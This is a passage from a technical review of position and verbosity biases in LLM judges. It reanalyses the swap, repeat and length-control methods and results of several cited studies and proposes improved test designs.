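Studies report three quantities as evidence on position bias. Lean is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, counted over both orders. Inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the two answers swap positions. Noise is how often the winner changes when the judge gets exactly the same prompt again.

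Noise alone can produce inconsistency. In the second row of the table, 44% of the winners change after a swap, but 40% would have changed on a repeat. For any single pair with no ties,

inconsistency − noise = lean²,

which here is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.20². Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, derive the same relation for two wordings of one instruction. Because a square is never negative, this excess remains visible when a judge leans to the first slot on some pairs and to the second on others, even if the average lean is zero. It is a poor detector of small effects, though, since a lean of 5 points adds only a quarter of a percentage point.

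Researchers often set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and assume that this removes the noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this by sending each prompt twice. Llama 3.3 70B always repeated its answer when choosing the better of two chatbot responses, but Mistral Small repeated its answer only 92% of the time when choosing the more relevant of two passages.

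A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be biased, since one that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored at least 0.95 for repeatability but had a strong position preference.

Repeatedly running a judge with the answers in one order can't measure its position bias, because this doesn't separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its content. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two judges repeatedly on 29 questions and counted which answer won the majority of runs. The first answer won on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. These counts show position bias only if the better answer was equally likely to be first or second. The gap of four questions between the judges is also well within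 chance, though Yagubyan calls it important. On the much larger set of pairs that Norman and colleagues used, the two models had almost the same position bias.

### Early results and a systematic study

The first studies found large order effects. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only the order of the answers could change the ranking of the models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) adds that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

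Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in all the judges they tested, mostly towards the first slot. They also renamed the assistants in the prompt to see whether the judges were responding to the position or the name. Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". A swap that moves the labels along with the answers would mix up these two preferences, so the labels should stay with the slots unless the test is about names.

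A later study shares the first half of its title with Soumik's paper. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software development benchmark. They measured how often a judge repeated its verdict on the same prompt and how often it chose the same winner after a swap. Their third measure, preference fairness, is negative for a lean to the first slot and positive for a lean to the second, and runs from −1 to 1. Some of their results:

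| Judge | Benchmark | Same verdict on a repeat | Same winner after a swap | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

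Noise can't explain these results, because the judges repeated their verdicts far more often than they kept the same winner after a swap. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of the DevBench pairs, nearly always in favour of the second slot. Gemini 1.5 Flash always repeated its verdicts but changed a third of them after a swap on MT-Bench, with little overall preference for either slot. It must therefore have favoured the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, which the model with a single p doesn't allow. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured opposite slots on DevBench. A correction for slot preference estimated on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

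Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality, and that prompt length made hardly any difference. The result on quality agrees with the log-odds model, but the way they measured the gap partly guarantees it. They calculated each candidate's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting inconsistent pairs as ties. A judge that was inconsistent on every pair would give both candidates a win rate of 50%, and so a quality gap of zero, however different the answers were. With two candidates, the measured gap can never exceed half the rate of consistent verdicts. A gap measured from human votes wouldn't depend on the judge's consistency.

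*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that position bias grows with the number of answers in the prompt. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the same winner in 70% of pairs but in only 34% of comparisons between three answers. Part of such a drop occurs because consistent choices are less likely by chance with three answers. If ties are not an option, a judge that picks at random will choose the same winner in both orders of a pair half the time, but in all three arrangements of three answers only one time in nine.

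### What identical answers can show

Soumik tested position bias by showing the judge the same answer twice. These pairs are part of a controlled set he built from 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated material for pairs that each isolate one bias. The judge could choose A, B or a tie.

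Soumik ran five judges between April and June 2025, and their position scores were at most 0.04. On 50 pairs, a score of 0.04 is a surplus of two verdicts for one slot. He concludes that position bias is now negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning explains the improvement over earlier studies.

Identical answers set q to exactly zero, where a slot preference should have the most effect. But a judge with a tie option can call a tie because it sees that the two texts are the same, without weighing their quality. In the log-odds model, such a judge might declare a tie whenever its log-odds lie between −0.6 and 0.6. With a slot preference of p = 0.49, it calls every identical pair a tie, so the test on identical answers finds no bias. But when the same judge compares two different answers with q = 0.3, the slot decides its verdict. If X is first, the log-odds are 0.79 and X wins.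 If X is second, they are −0.19 and the judge calls a tie.

Soumik's results on real answers suggest that this happened. He also ran the judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs, first in one order and then in both, with a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The second procedure turned some of the original verdicts into ties. If noise were the only reason, it should have cost the first and second answers about equally many wins. Assuming that the first call in the second procedure repeated the original verdict, the losses follow from his counts:

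| Judge | Wins the first answer lost | Wins the second answer lost | Position bias in Norman and colleagues, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 8 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 11 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 30 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 23 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 | 6 | 0.250 |

All five judges took more wins from the first answer than from the second, and for the two Gemini models the difference is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's losses may be slightly too high because nine of its results are missing from the second procedure. Soumik distinguishes position bias from what he calls position sensitivity, the tendency to reverse a verdict when the order changes, but sensitivity that mostly favours one slot is position bias by the definition used here.

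So identical pairs with a tie option understate the bias, and their low scores are best read as evidence that the judges recognise duplicates. Removing the tie option would reveal the slot preference, but it could exaggerate the practical problem, because the judge would have to choose a slot with no difference between the answers to guide it. A better test is to use real pairs of similar quality and present each pair in both orders.

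### Slot preference in the 2026 studies

Norman and colleagues ran such a test with 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, each shown in both orders. They measured how far the share of verdicts for the first slot was from one half. When there are no ties, doubling this distance gives the size of the lean on Soumik's scale, as in the last column of the table above.

The undoubled figures ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one slot about 69% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

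The two studies agree that Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slot preference but disagree on its size. Soumik's counts imply a preference of about (28 − 6)/400 = 0.055, compared with 0.250 in the other study. They disagree altogether about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in the prompts and pairs may explain this, as may ties. The formula in *Reliability without Validity* gives zero for an unbiased judge only if the analyst leaves ties out. If ties are included, an unbiased judge that calls 20% of pairs a tie chooses the first slot 40% of the time, which would count as a bias of 0.10.

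An early version of JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, could not distinguish slot preference from accuracy on pairwise tasks, because the correct answer came first in every pair. Soumik cites that version's result that eight of nine judges always answered A, which seemed to show much stronger slot preference. A judge that was always right would also have answered A every time, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn that version because of this flaw.

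The new version of JudgeSense has 880 items, 380 of them pairwise, and shows each pair in both orders without a tie option. Across 25 judges, the median share of verdicts for the first slot was 51.8% when judges chose the more relevant passage and 50.4% when they chose the better response. The highest share for any judge on either task was 60%, a lean of 20 points. The lowest was 4.5%, from a Claude model whose output the researchers often couldn't parse. JudgeSense therefore no longer supports the claim that most judges nearly always choose the first slot. The medians show that the judges share no strong lean, but individual judges may still have sizeable ones.

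### What the reference adds

Researchers can detect position bias without human ratings or an answer key. If swapping the order of the answers changes the winner more often than repeating the comparison in the same order does, the order has an effect. Researchers do need such a reference to measure how many correct verdicts are lost to this effect.

Suppose a judge with little noise picks a different winner on 20 of 100 pairs when the answers swap positions, and that each of these 20 pairs has a better answer. One of the judge's two verdicts on each pair must be correct, so in a random order it gets about 10 of the 20 right. If it would have gotten 13 right without position bias, the bias reduces its correct verdicts by about three, but if it would have gotten only 10 right anyway, the bias doesn't reduce them. The 80 consistent verdicts need checking too, because a judge can choose the wrong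 answer in both orders.

For comparing models, how slots are assigned matters more than this loss. In the example with p = 0.49, X wins 80% of the time if it is always first, 60% if it is always second and 70% if the order is random. The random-order rate is only one point below the order-free rate of 71%. A fixed order can be off by 11 points, always in the same direction, and so can rank models wrongly on a leaderboard.

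The usual remedy, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. Soumik measured how this changed the judges' agreement with the correct labels. MT-Bench has human labels, and 97 of his 400 pairs are ties. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing in some way.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
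|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the order of the answers helps every judge on MT-Bench, where a tie is sometimes the right label, but hurts every judge on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. Soumik therefore advises against swapping on data like LLMBar. He puts the loss there at 3 to 13 points in his text, but his table shows 1.5 to 11.1.

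But the loss comes from the rule for ties, not the swap. Giving each answer half a point when the verdicts disagree yields the average of the two orders, so it loses nothing compared with a random order. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds is better still. For example, if X has a 90% chance of winning when first and 45% when second, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.20. Their average of 1.00 favours X, whereas the usual rule would most likely record a tie.

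Probabilities also allow a finer measure of the order effect. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the judge's graded judgments in the two orders and averages both the size of the difference and its square. Squaring gives more weight to large differences. In pairwise judging, leaving out the judge's written reasoning always lowered the average square, even where it raised the average size, so written reasoning seems to make extreme order effects more common.

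### Order effects when the judge scores one answer

A pointwise prompt contains only one completion, but it usually also lists what each score means, in order from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) listed these descriptions from 5 to 1, or in random order, and had five judges rescore the same completions. Between 19% and 46% of the scores changed, depending on the judge and the dataset.

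The control here is again the same text under another order, but a changed score need not be due to the order. Li and colleagues also tried a change that left the order alone, replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A. This offers a rough idea of how many scores change after any small alteration to the prompt. On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses, the shares of changed scores were:

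| Judge | Descriptions reversed | Descriptions in random order | Letters instead of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% |

Reversing the descriptions changed more of GPT-4o's scores than swapping numbers for letters did, but only by about 5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B the difference was about 16 points, so the order probably affects the smaller model more.

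A repeat of the unchanged prompt would be a better baseline than the letters. Li and colleagues relied on a temperature of zero to make the scores repeatable, but it is doubtful that this works for small models. In JudgeSense, Qwen3-8B gave the same 1-to-5 coherence rating on only 73% of identical prompts at that temperature, compared with 98% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

Even a real order effect doesn't necessarily favour any model. Every completion in an evaluation normally gets the same scoring prompt, so an order that lowers all scores by the same amount only makes the judge stricter. The ranking can change if the order affects some completions more than others, for example if it makes the judge avoid the top score, which narrows the gap between good and excellent answers. The share of changed scores isn't enough to detect this, because it doesn't include the direction of the changes. Fitting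 the judge's scores against a reference under each order would show whether the intercept or the slope changes. A change in the intercept alone doesn't affect the ranking, but a change in the slope can, and it would also distort an estimate of self-preference that assumed the old slope.

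## Verbosity bias, where length and quality are mixed

Swapping two answers changes their positions without changing their text, but making an answer longer or shorter changes its words, which may also make it better or worse. Every completion also has a length, so a preference for length can affect any group of completions. Longer answers are often better as well. Someone who asks how to treat a burn gets more from 200 words on cooling it, covering it and when to see a doctor than from 60 words on cooling alone, so a judge is right to prefer the longer answer.

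A comparison can be free of verbosity bias even though no single completion is, because a preference that depends only on length cannot affect a judge's choice between two answers of the same length. The control is therefore either a pair of answers of similar length or the same answer at a different length.

Two answers rarely have exactly the same length, so length matching has to allow some difference. Suppose each doubling of length adds 0.6 to the log-odds that the judge picks the longer answer. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, the judge picks the longer one σ(0.6) = 65% of the time. If it is only 10% longer, the added log-odds are 0.6 × log₂(1.1) = 0.08, and the judge picks it 52% of the time. Allowing a 10% difference would therefore leave up to about two of the 15 percentage points of bias in the control.

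Matching also changes the sample. If one model writes 400 words on average and another writes 150, the matched pairs consist of the first model's shortest answers and the second's longest, which probably come from unusual prompts. Editing one answer keeps the prompt and the author the same, but it only works if the edit doesn't change the quality.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use "verbosity bias" for at least three quantities:

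- the padding effect, the change in the judge's score when someone adds words but no content
- the length gap at equal quality, the difference in the judge's scores between long and short answers with the same reference score
- the excess over human taste, the judge's gap between long and short answers minus the human raters' gap

An invented example shows that they can differ in sign. The reference score here counts how many of five required points an answer covers.

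| Answer | Words | Required points covered | Judge | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Long, with worked examples | 200 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Short, padded | 200 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

1. The padding effect is 3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2, so the judge dislikes filler.
2. The length gap at equal quality is 3.9 − 3.6 = +0.3, so the judge favours the longer of two answers that cover the same points.
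3. The excess over human taste is (3.9 − 3.6) − (3.9 − 3.2) = −0.4, so the judge rewards length less than people do.

The results are compatible because the long answer contains worked examples, which aren't included in the count of required points and which people like even more than the judge does. The padding effect matters most to a developer who trains a model on the judge's scores, since the model can learn to pad its answers. The judge's preference for longer answers of equal quality matters when the reference covers everything the grading should reward. The degree to which the judge favors length more than people do matters when the judge is used in place of users.

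The last two quantities cannot be separated when human ratings are the reference, because comparing long and short answers that people rated equally already accounts for human taste. Separating them requires a reference that does not depend on length, such as an answer key.

### Adding words without content

The controlled set that Soumik built uses 50 length pairs to measure the padding effect. Each pair compares a base answer with an expansion that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The shorter answers average 64 words and the longer ones 178. Another 25 pairs test the opposite case, where the extra length is useful. Each compares a thorough answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 182.

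Each padding score below is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the complete answer to the cut one.

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, reasoning first | Padding, reasoning and rubric, both orders | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
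| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o respond more to quality. The sample of 50 pairs is small for dividing the models this way. The 95% interval for Claude's score of −0.12 could be as wide as −0.40 to 0.16, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash as wide as −0.03 to 0.51, though ties would narrow both. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still clearly above zero, and Llama's is clearly above Claude's.

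The division also depends on the prompt. When the judges had to reason before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 and Claude's turned slightly positive. With the combined prompt, all five judges favoured the longer answer. Its rubric covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but not conciseness, so a judge that follows it may well reward elaboration. The rubric can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's score had already risen without it.

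Slot preference is a smaller worry. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a preference for the first slot adds (34 − 16)/50 = 0.36 times its size to the padding score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the preference of 0.25 that Norman and colleagues found would add 0.09, more than a third of its +0.24. But its score was higher when it judged every pair in both orders. In the 16 pairs where the longer answer came second, the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so about a third of the data compares texts that differ in unplanned ways.

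The extra words may also have some value. A 64-word answer to a coding question may be too terse, and an explanation may help the reader even if it adds no facts. Soumik acknowledges that the pairs may confound length with the quality of the filler. His scoring rule treats a tie as the right verdict, but he writes in his discussion that a judge focused on quality might weakly favour the shorter answer. By that second standard, Claude's −0.12 is not a bias, and GPT-4o's near-zero score means it rates filler slightly too highly.

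The truncated pairs show that the judges don't simply prefer short answers. These pairs can't show that a judge recognises completeness, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. That would require pairs in which the longer answer is less complete, such as a thorough 180-word answer against a padded 480-word answer that omits half the points, and neither set contains any.

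### Length at equal human ratings

To check their estimates of self-preference, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested whether length was linked to score in ordinary completions. They added a length term to the regression, with a separate coefficient for each judge. To compute the term, they took each completion's number of tokens (words or pieces of words), subtracted the mean for the nine completions of that prompt, and divided by the standard deviation. They then applied the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the nine completions average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, one with 250 tokens gets tanh(1) = 0.76 and one with 300 gets tanh(2) = 0.96, so the first 50 tokens above the mean add much more than the next 50.

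When the equation left out the human ratings, the judges' scores rose with length on all six dimensions, even conciseness, which the rubric defines as staying focused on the request. With the human ratings included, the link between length and score "effectively disappears". The estimates of self-preference and family bias hardly changed, so a difference in how much judges and raters favor length does not explain them.

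The link could vanish in this way only if the human ratings also rose with length. The result therefore shows that judges and people responded to length similarly, but not whether they were right to do so.

Noise in the human ratings makes the near-zero length coefficient a little more surprising. If the raters' errors are random and the longer completions really were better, this noise should give even a judge with no length bias a positive coefficient, just as it can create a false self-preference. A coefficient of about zero would then suggest that the judges rewarded length slightly less than the raters did. It is also an average over tasks, so a judge that rewarded length in open-ended answers and penalized it in summaries could have a coefficient near zero.

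### Two earlier steps

Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had already concluded that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did. They compared how often the judge agreed with people when people chose the longer answer and when they chose the shorter one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with the raw link in their own data, although that link disappeared when they added human ratings.

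If longer answers are usually better, the measure can show a bias in an impartial judge. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. When people choose the longer answer, they are nearly always right, and the judge agrees with them 88% of the time. When they choose the shorter answer, they are wrong in almost a third of cases, and the judge agrees only 65% of the time. This gap looks like a strong preference for length, though neither the people nor the judge has one.

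Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to correct a leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model, and a model could raise its win rate by writing more. The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of preferring the model = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + prompt term.

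The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the regression predicts when the length difference is zero. For example, if the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6, the prompt term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.66, which gives a raw win rate of 66%. Removing the length term leaves log-odds of 0.2 and a win rate of 55%. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) from 0.94 to 0.98.

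This correction uses regression to match answers by length, without a reference score for each answer. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction can remove some of the credit they deserve for completeness. The better agreement with Chatbot Arena suggests that the correction removed more error than real difference in quality from that ranking, but it doesn't show that the judge overvalued length in any particular comparison.

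### Bridge, a model of the judge's departures from human taste

A judge's apparent bias can be much smaller when human ratings are the baseline. Suppose a judge's verdicts favour the longer answer by 20 points and human raters' votes favour it by 15. The judge has a bias of 20 points if the baseline is zero, but it exceeds the human preference by only 5.

A simple subtraction like this leaves out everything else that distinguishes long answers from short ones. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge that estimates the effect of length alongside those of many other features. It starts from a latent score Zʰ, a number nobody observes, which stands for how much people like an answer or how much they prefer the second of two answers to the first. The judge has a latent score of its own:

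Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature such as length, and its weight γ is how much that feature shifts the judge's scores away from human preferences. If the weight for length is negative, the judge gives the longer of two answers a lower score when people like both equally.

Ordered logistic regression turns the latent scores into verdicts. With two cutoffs α₁ and α₂, people prefer the first answer with probability σ(α₁ − Zʰ), prefer the second with probability 1 − σ(α₂ − Zʰ), and otherwise call a tie. The judge's verdicts follow the same formula with Zˡ and cutoffs of its own. Take cutoffs of −0.5 and 0.5 for both, β = 1, a length weight of −0.5, and a second answer that is one standard deviation longer than the first. If Zʰ = 0.8, then Zˡ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3:

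| | First answer preferred | Tie | Second, longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 21% | 57% |
| Judge | 31% | 24% | 45% |

The latent human score can't be measured, but the judge's probabilities can, and these are enough to fit the model:

1. Obtain the judge's probability for each possible verdict. For the GPT judges, Maia Polo and colleagues read it from the probabilities the model assigned to its output. For the others, they sampled 50 verdicts with written reasoning and counted them.
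2. Find the latent scores Zˡ and the cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities.
3. Rearrange the equation to Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …)/β. Fit an ordered logistic regression of the human verdicts on Zˡ and the features, and calculate β and the γ's from its coefficients.

The team applied this to BiGGen Bench, where people had scored answers individually, and to 5,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features, some counted by software and some scored by GPT-4o mini, and merged strongly correlated ones. This left 31 features for BiGGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena, which they scaled to a standard deviation of one. The "text length" feature combines the counts of words, characters, sentences and unique words.

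Every judge had a negative weight for length on both datasets, and all twelve weights stayed significant after a correction for testing many features:

| Judge | Length, BiGGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity and engagement, Chatbot Arena | Length weight divided by creativity weight, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 1.6 |
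| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 1.5 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 1.6 |

Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that LLM judges favour brevity relative to humans. This contradicts the usual account of verbosity bias, so the sign of their estimated weights needs checking. In one of their tests, GPT-4o mini stood in for the human raters and also served as the judge, and the team lowered the judge's latent score for answers with bold or italic words. The weight for that feature fell from −0.26 to −1.26, which confirms that a negative weight means the judge is less favourable than the raters. The test shows less about the accuracy of the weights, because subtracting a feature from the judge's score necessarily lowers its weight by exactly 1, whatever error the first estimate contained.

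### What the negative weights mean

The weight for length applies with all other features held fixed, but some of them usually change with length. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4.1 has a weight of −0.39 for length but +0.16 for the number of paragraphs and line breaks, so an answer one standard deviation higher on both loses 0.23 from the two combined rather than 0.39. Another of the fixed features is a conciseness score from GPT-4o mini. The weight for length therefore compares long and short answers that GPT-4o mini rated about equally concise, and these are unlikely to differ mainly in filler. This makes it weak evidence about padding, so Llama 3.3 70B's preference for padded answers in Soumik's pairs doesn't contradict the smaller Llama model's negative weight.

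No feature measures completeness. If people reward complete answers more than the judge does, and complete answers are longer, the model will attribute the difference to length. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the weights as associations rather than causal effects, because they observed answer lengths and did not change them.

The instructions may have lowered some weights as well. For Chatbot Arena, Selene, Prometheus and Llama were instructed to consider whether the answers were concise, defined as "clear and not verbose or excessive". People voting on the site had no such instruction, so a judge that followed it would rate long answers lower than they did, and that shouldn't be called a bias. But the GPT judges, which were instead asked for the best output from a human perspective, also had negative weights.

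Random error in the judge's scores is a more general problem, and it could produce negative weights by itself. The last step of the fitting predicts human verdicts from the judge's score and the length. Suppose the judge has no length bias, long answers are truly better than short ones by 1 point on average, and half of the variation in the judge's scores within each length group is error. If a long and a short answer get the same score, the long one is better by (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 points on average, because its score is more likely to be too low. People notice the difference and rate the long answer higher, so the regression makes the judge appear to undervalue length.

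In general, if r is the share of that variation that reflects real quality and D is the average advantage of long answers, the false weight is

γ = −(1 − r)D / r.

For D = 1, the apparent length effect is −1.0 when r = 0.5 and −0.25 when r = 0.8. The poorer judge therefore appears four times as averse to length as the better one, though neither has any aversion. This is an inference from the model's equations. Maia Polo and colleagues' simulation of the model's robustness doesn't test it, because they drew the features independently of the human score, so long answers were no better than short ones.

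The published weights fit this explanation quite well. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, have the largest weights, and GPT-4.1 has the smallest. On Chatbot Arena the length weights differ by a factor of almost four across judges, but the ratio of the length weight to the creativity weight stays between 1.5 and 1.7. This would happen if the feature coefficients in the regression on human verdicts were much the same for every judge and only β differed. Maia Polo and colleagues take the similar profiles as a sign that the judges inherited common biases from similar training. The profiles could equally reflect the preferences of the human voters, who like long and engaging answers. Those preferences would appear in the weights wherever a judge's score predicts them poorly. In either case, the table does not rank the judges by their bias against length.

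Noise thus biases the two kinds of regression in opposite directions. Predicting the judge's score from human ratings and length, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, overstates the judge's preference for length when long answers are better, while predicting human ratings from the judge's score and length, as Bridge does, understates it. Researchers with both sets of scores can run both regressions on the same data. If the errors are random, the amount by which the judge's preference for length truly exceeds people's lies between the two results. In the published studies, the first regression gave roughly zero and the second gave negative values. The studies used different judges and datasets, so this range is rough, but it suggests that the judges don't prefer length much more than people do.

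Maia Polo and colleagues also cite their result as evidence against length-controlled win rates. GPT-4 Turbo, the main judge on AlpacaEval, had length weights of −0.49 on BiGGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena. If the judge already rewards length less than people do, removing its remaining reward for length should move its preferences further from theirs. They argue that corrections should be relative to human preferences, since removing the effect of a feature that both people and judges value can increase the disagreement between them. They attribute their conflict with Dubois and colleagues to the level of analysis, since one study looks at individual answers and the other at whole models. They consider individual answers the more reliable basis.

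The principle is sound for a judge meant to predict human preference, but both findings could be true. One developer's model might pad every answer, which the judge rewards and people don't. Among the answers of any one model, the longer ones might also be more thorough, and people might reward this more than the judge does. In that case, removing the effect of length would improve the ranking of the models, while a regression on individual answers could still give length a negative weight. For a leaderboard, agreement between the rankings is the more relevant test.

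The length weight has had modest practical value so far. Maia Polo and colleagues found that Bridge brought judges closer to human verdicts with only 20 to 320 human labels, but most of the gain came from a version with no features, which only rescales the judge's score. They also split the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones and found no significant differences between judges and people on the technical ones. The smaller sample probably explains this, because GPT-4.1's length weight was similar on technical prompts (−0.60) and non-technical ones (−0.55).

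### Matching wrong answers by length

None of these methods shows whether length makes a judge choose a worse answer. The outcome matching that Roytburg and colleagues used for self-preference could be adapted to find out, by testing whether a judge votes for a long wrong answer more often than for an equally wrong answer of ordinary length. This is a proposal, and none of the studies above carried it out. It needs prompts with an answer key and several models' answers to each:

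1. Choose a correct answer as the opponent.
2. Find a wrong answer whose length is within 10% of the opponent's, and another that is at least twice as long. Neither should come from the judge or its relatives.
3. Show the judge each wrong answer against the same opponent, in both orders, and average the votes.
4. Subtract the vote for the ordinary wrong answer from the vote for the long one, and test whether the mean difference over all prompts is above zero.

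The ordinary wrong answer is the control because it is about as long as the opponent. If the difference between the two votes has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 155 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a mean difference of 5 points.

This method has the same weakness as the original. Two wrong answers may not be equally persuasive, and the longer one may contain more correct steps before its mistake. Sampling both answers from one model would remove differences between authors, and requiring the same wrong result would remove some of the differences in content.

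Adding a copy of the ordinary wrong answer padded with filler would separate the effect of length from the effect of other features of long answers. Suppose the judge votes for the ordinary wrong answer 30% of the time, for its padded copy 33% of the time and for the naturally long wrong answer 42% of the time. The extra words alone account for 3 points of the 12-point gap between the ordinary and naturally long answers. The other 9 come from something else in long answers, such as more detailed reasoning, so a model's developers would not remove them by cutting filler.

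## Style, authority and author labels, where the cue can be added to a text

Adding a heading, a citation or an author's name changes an answer much less than padding it does. An experimenter can add only the cue to a finished completion and use the original as the control. Swapping the order of two answers controls for content equally well, but adding a cue also works with a single completion and lets the experimenter choose which answer gets the cue and how strong it is.

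### Building a counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one input that differ only in the feature under test. In practice something else usually changes a little too:

| Cue | Version with the cue | Version without it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | The content under headings, with bullet points and bold type | The same content in plain prose | Wording, and how easy the text is to read |
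| False citation | The answer plus a reference to an invented book | The answer alone | Length, and the honesty of the answer |
| Majority opinion | Instructions stating that 90% of people prefer one answer | The same instructions without that sentence | The evidence the judge has |
| Author's name | The answer with an author's name | The same answer with another name or none | What the judge expects of the text |

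*Justice or Prejudice?* illustrates the false citation with two answers to a question about vectors, one weaker than the other. A language model invents a book on the topic and adds a reference to it, with surname, year and page number, to the weaker answer. The judge compares the two answers with and without the reference, and its verdict should stay the same. The choice of the weaker answer matters because a judge that detects the invention should mark that answer down, which leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

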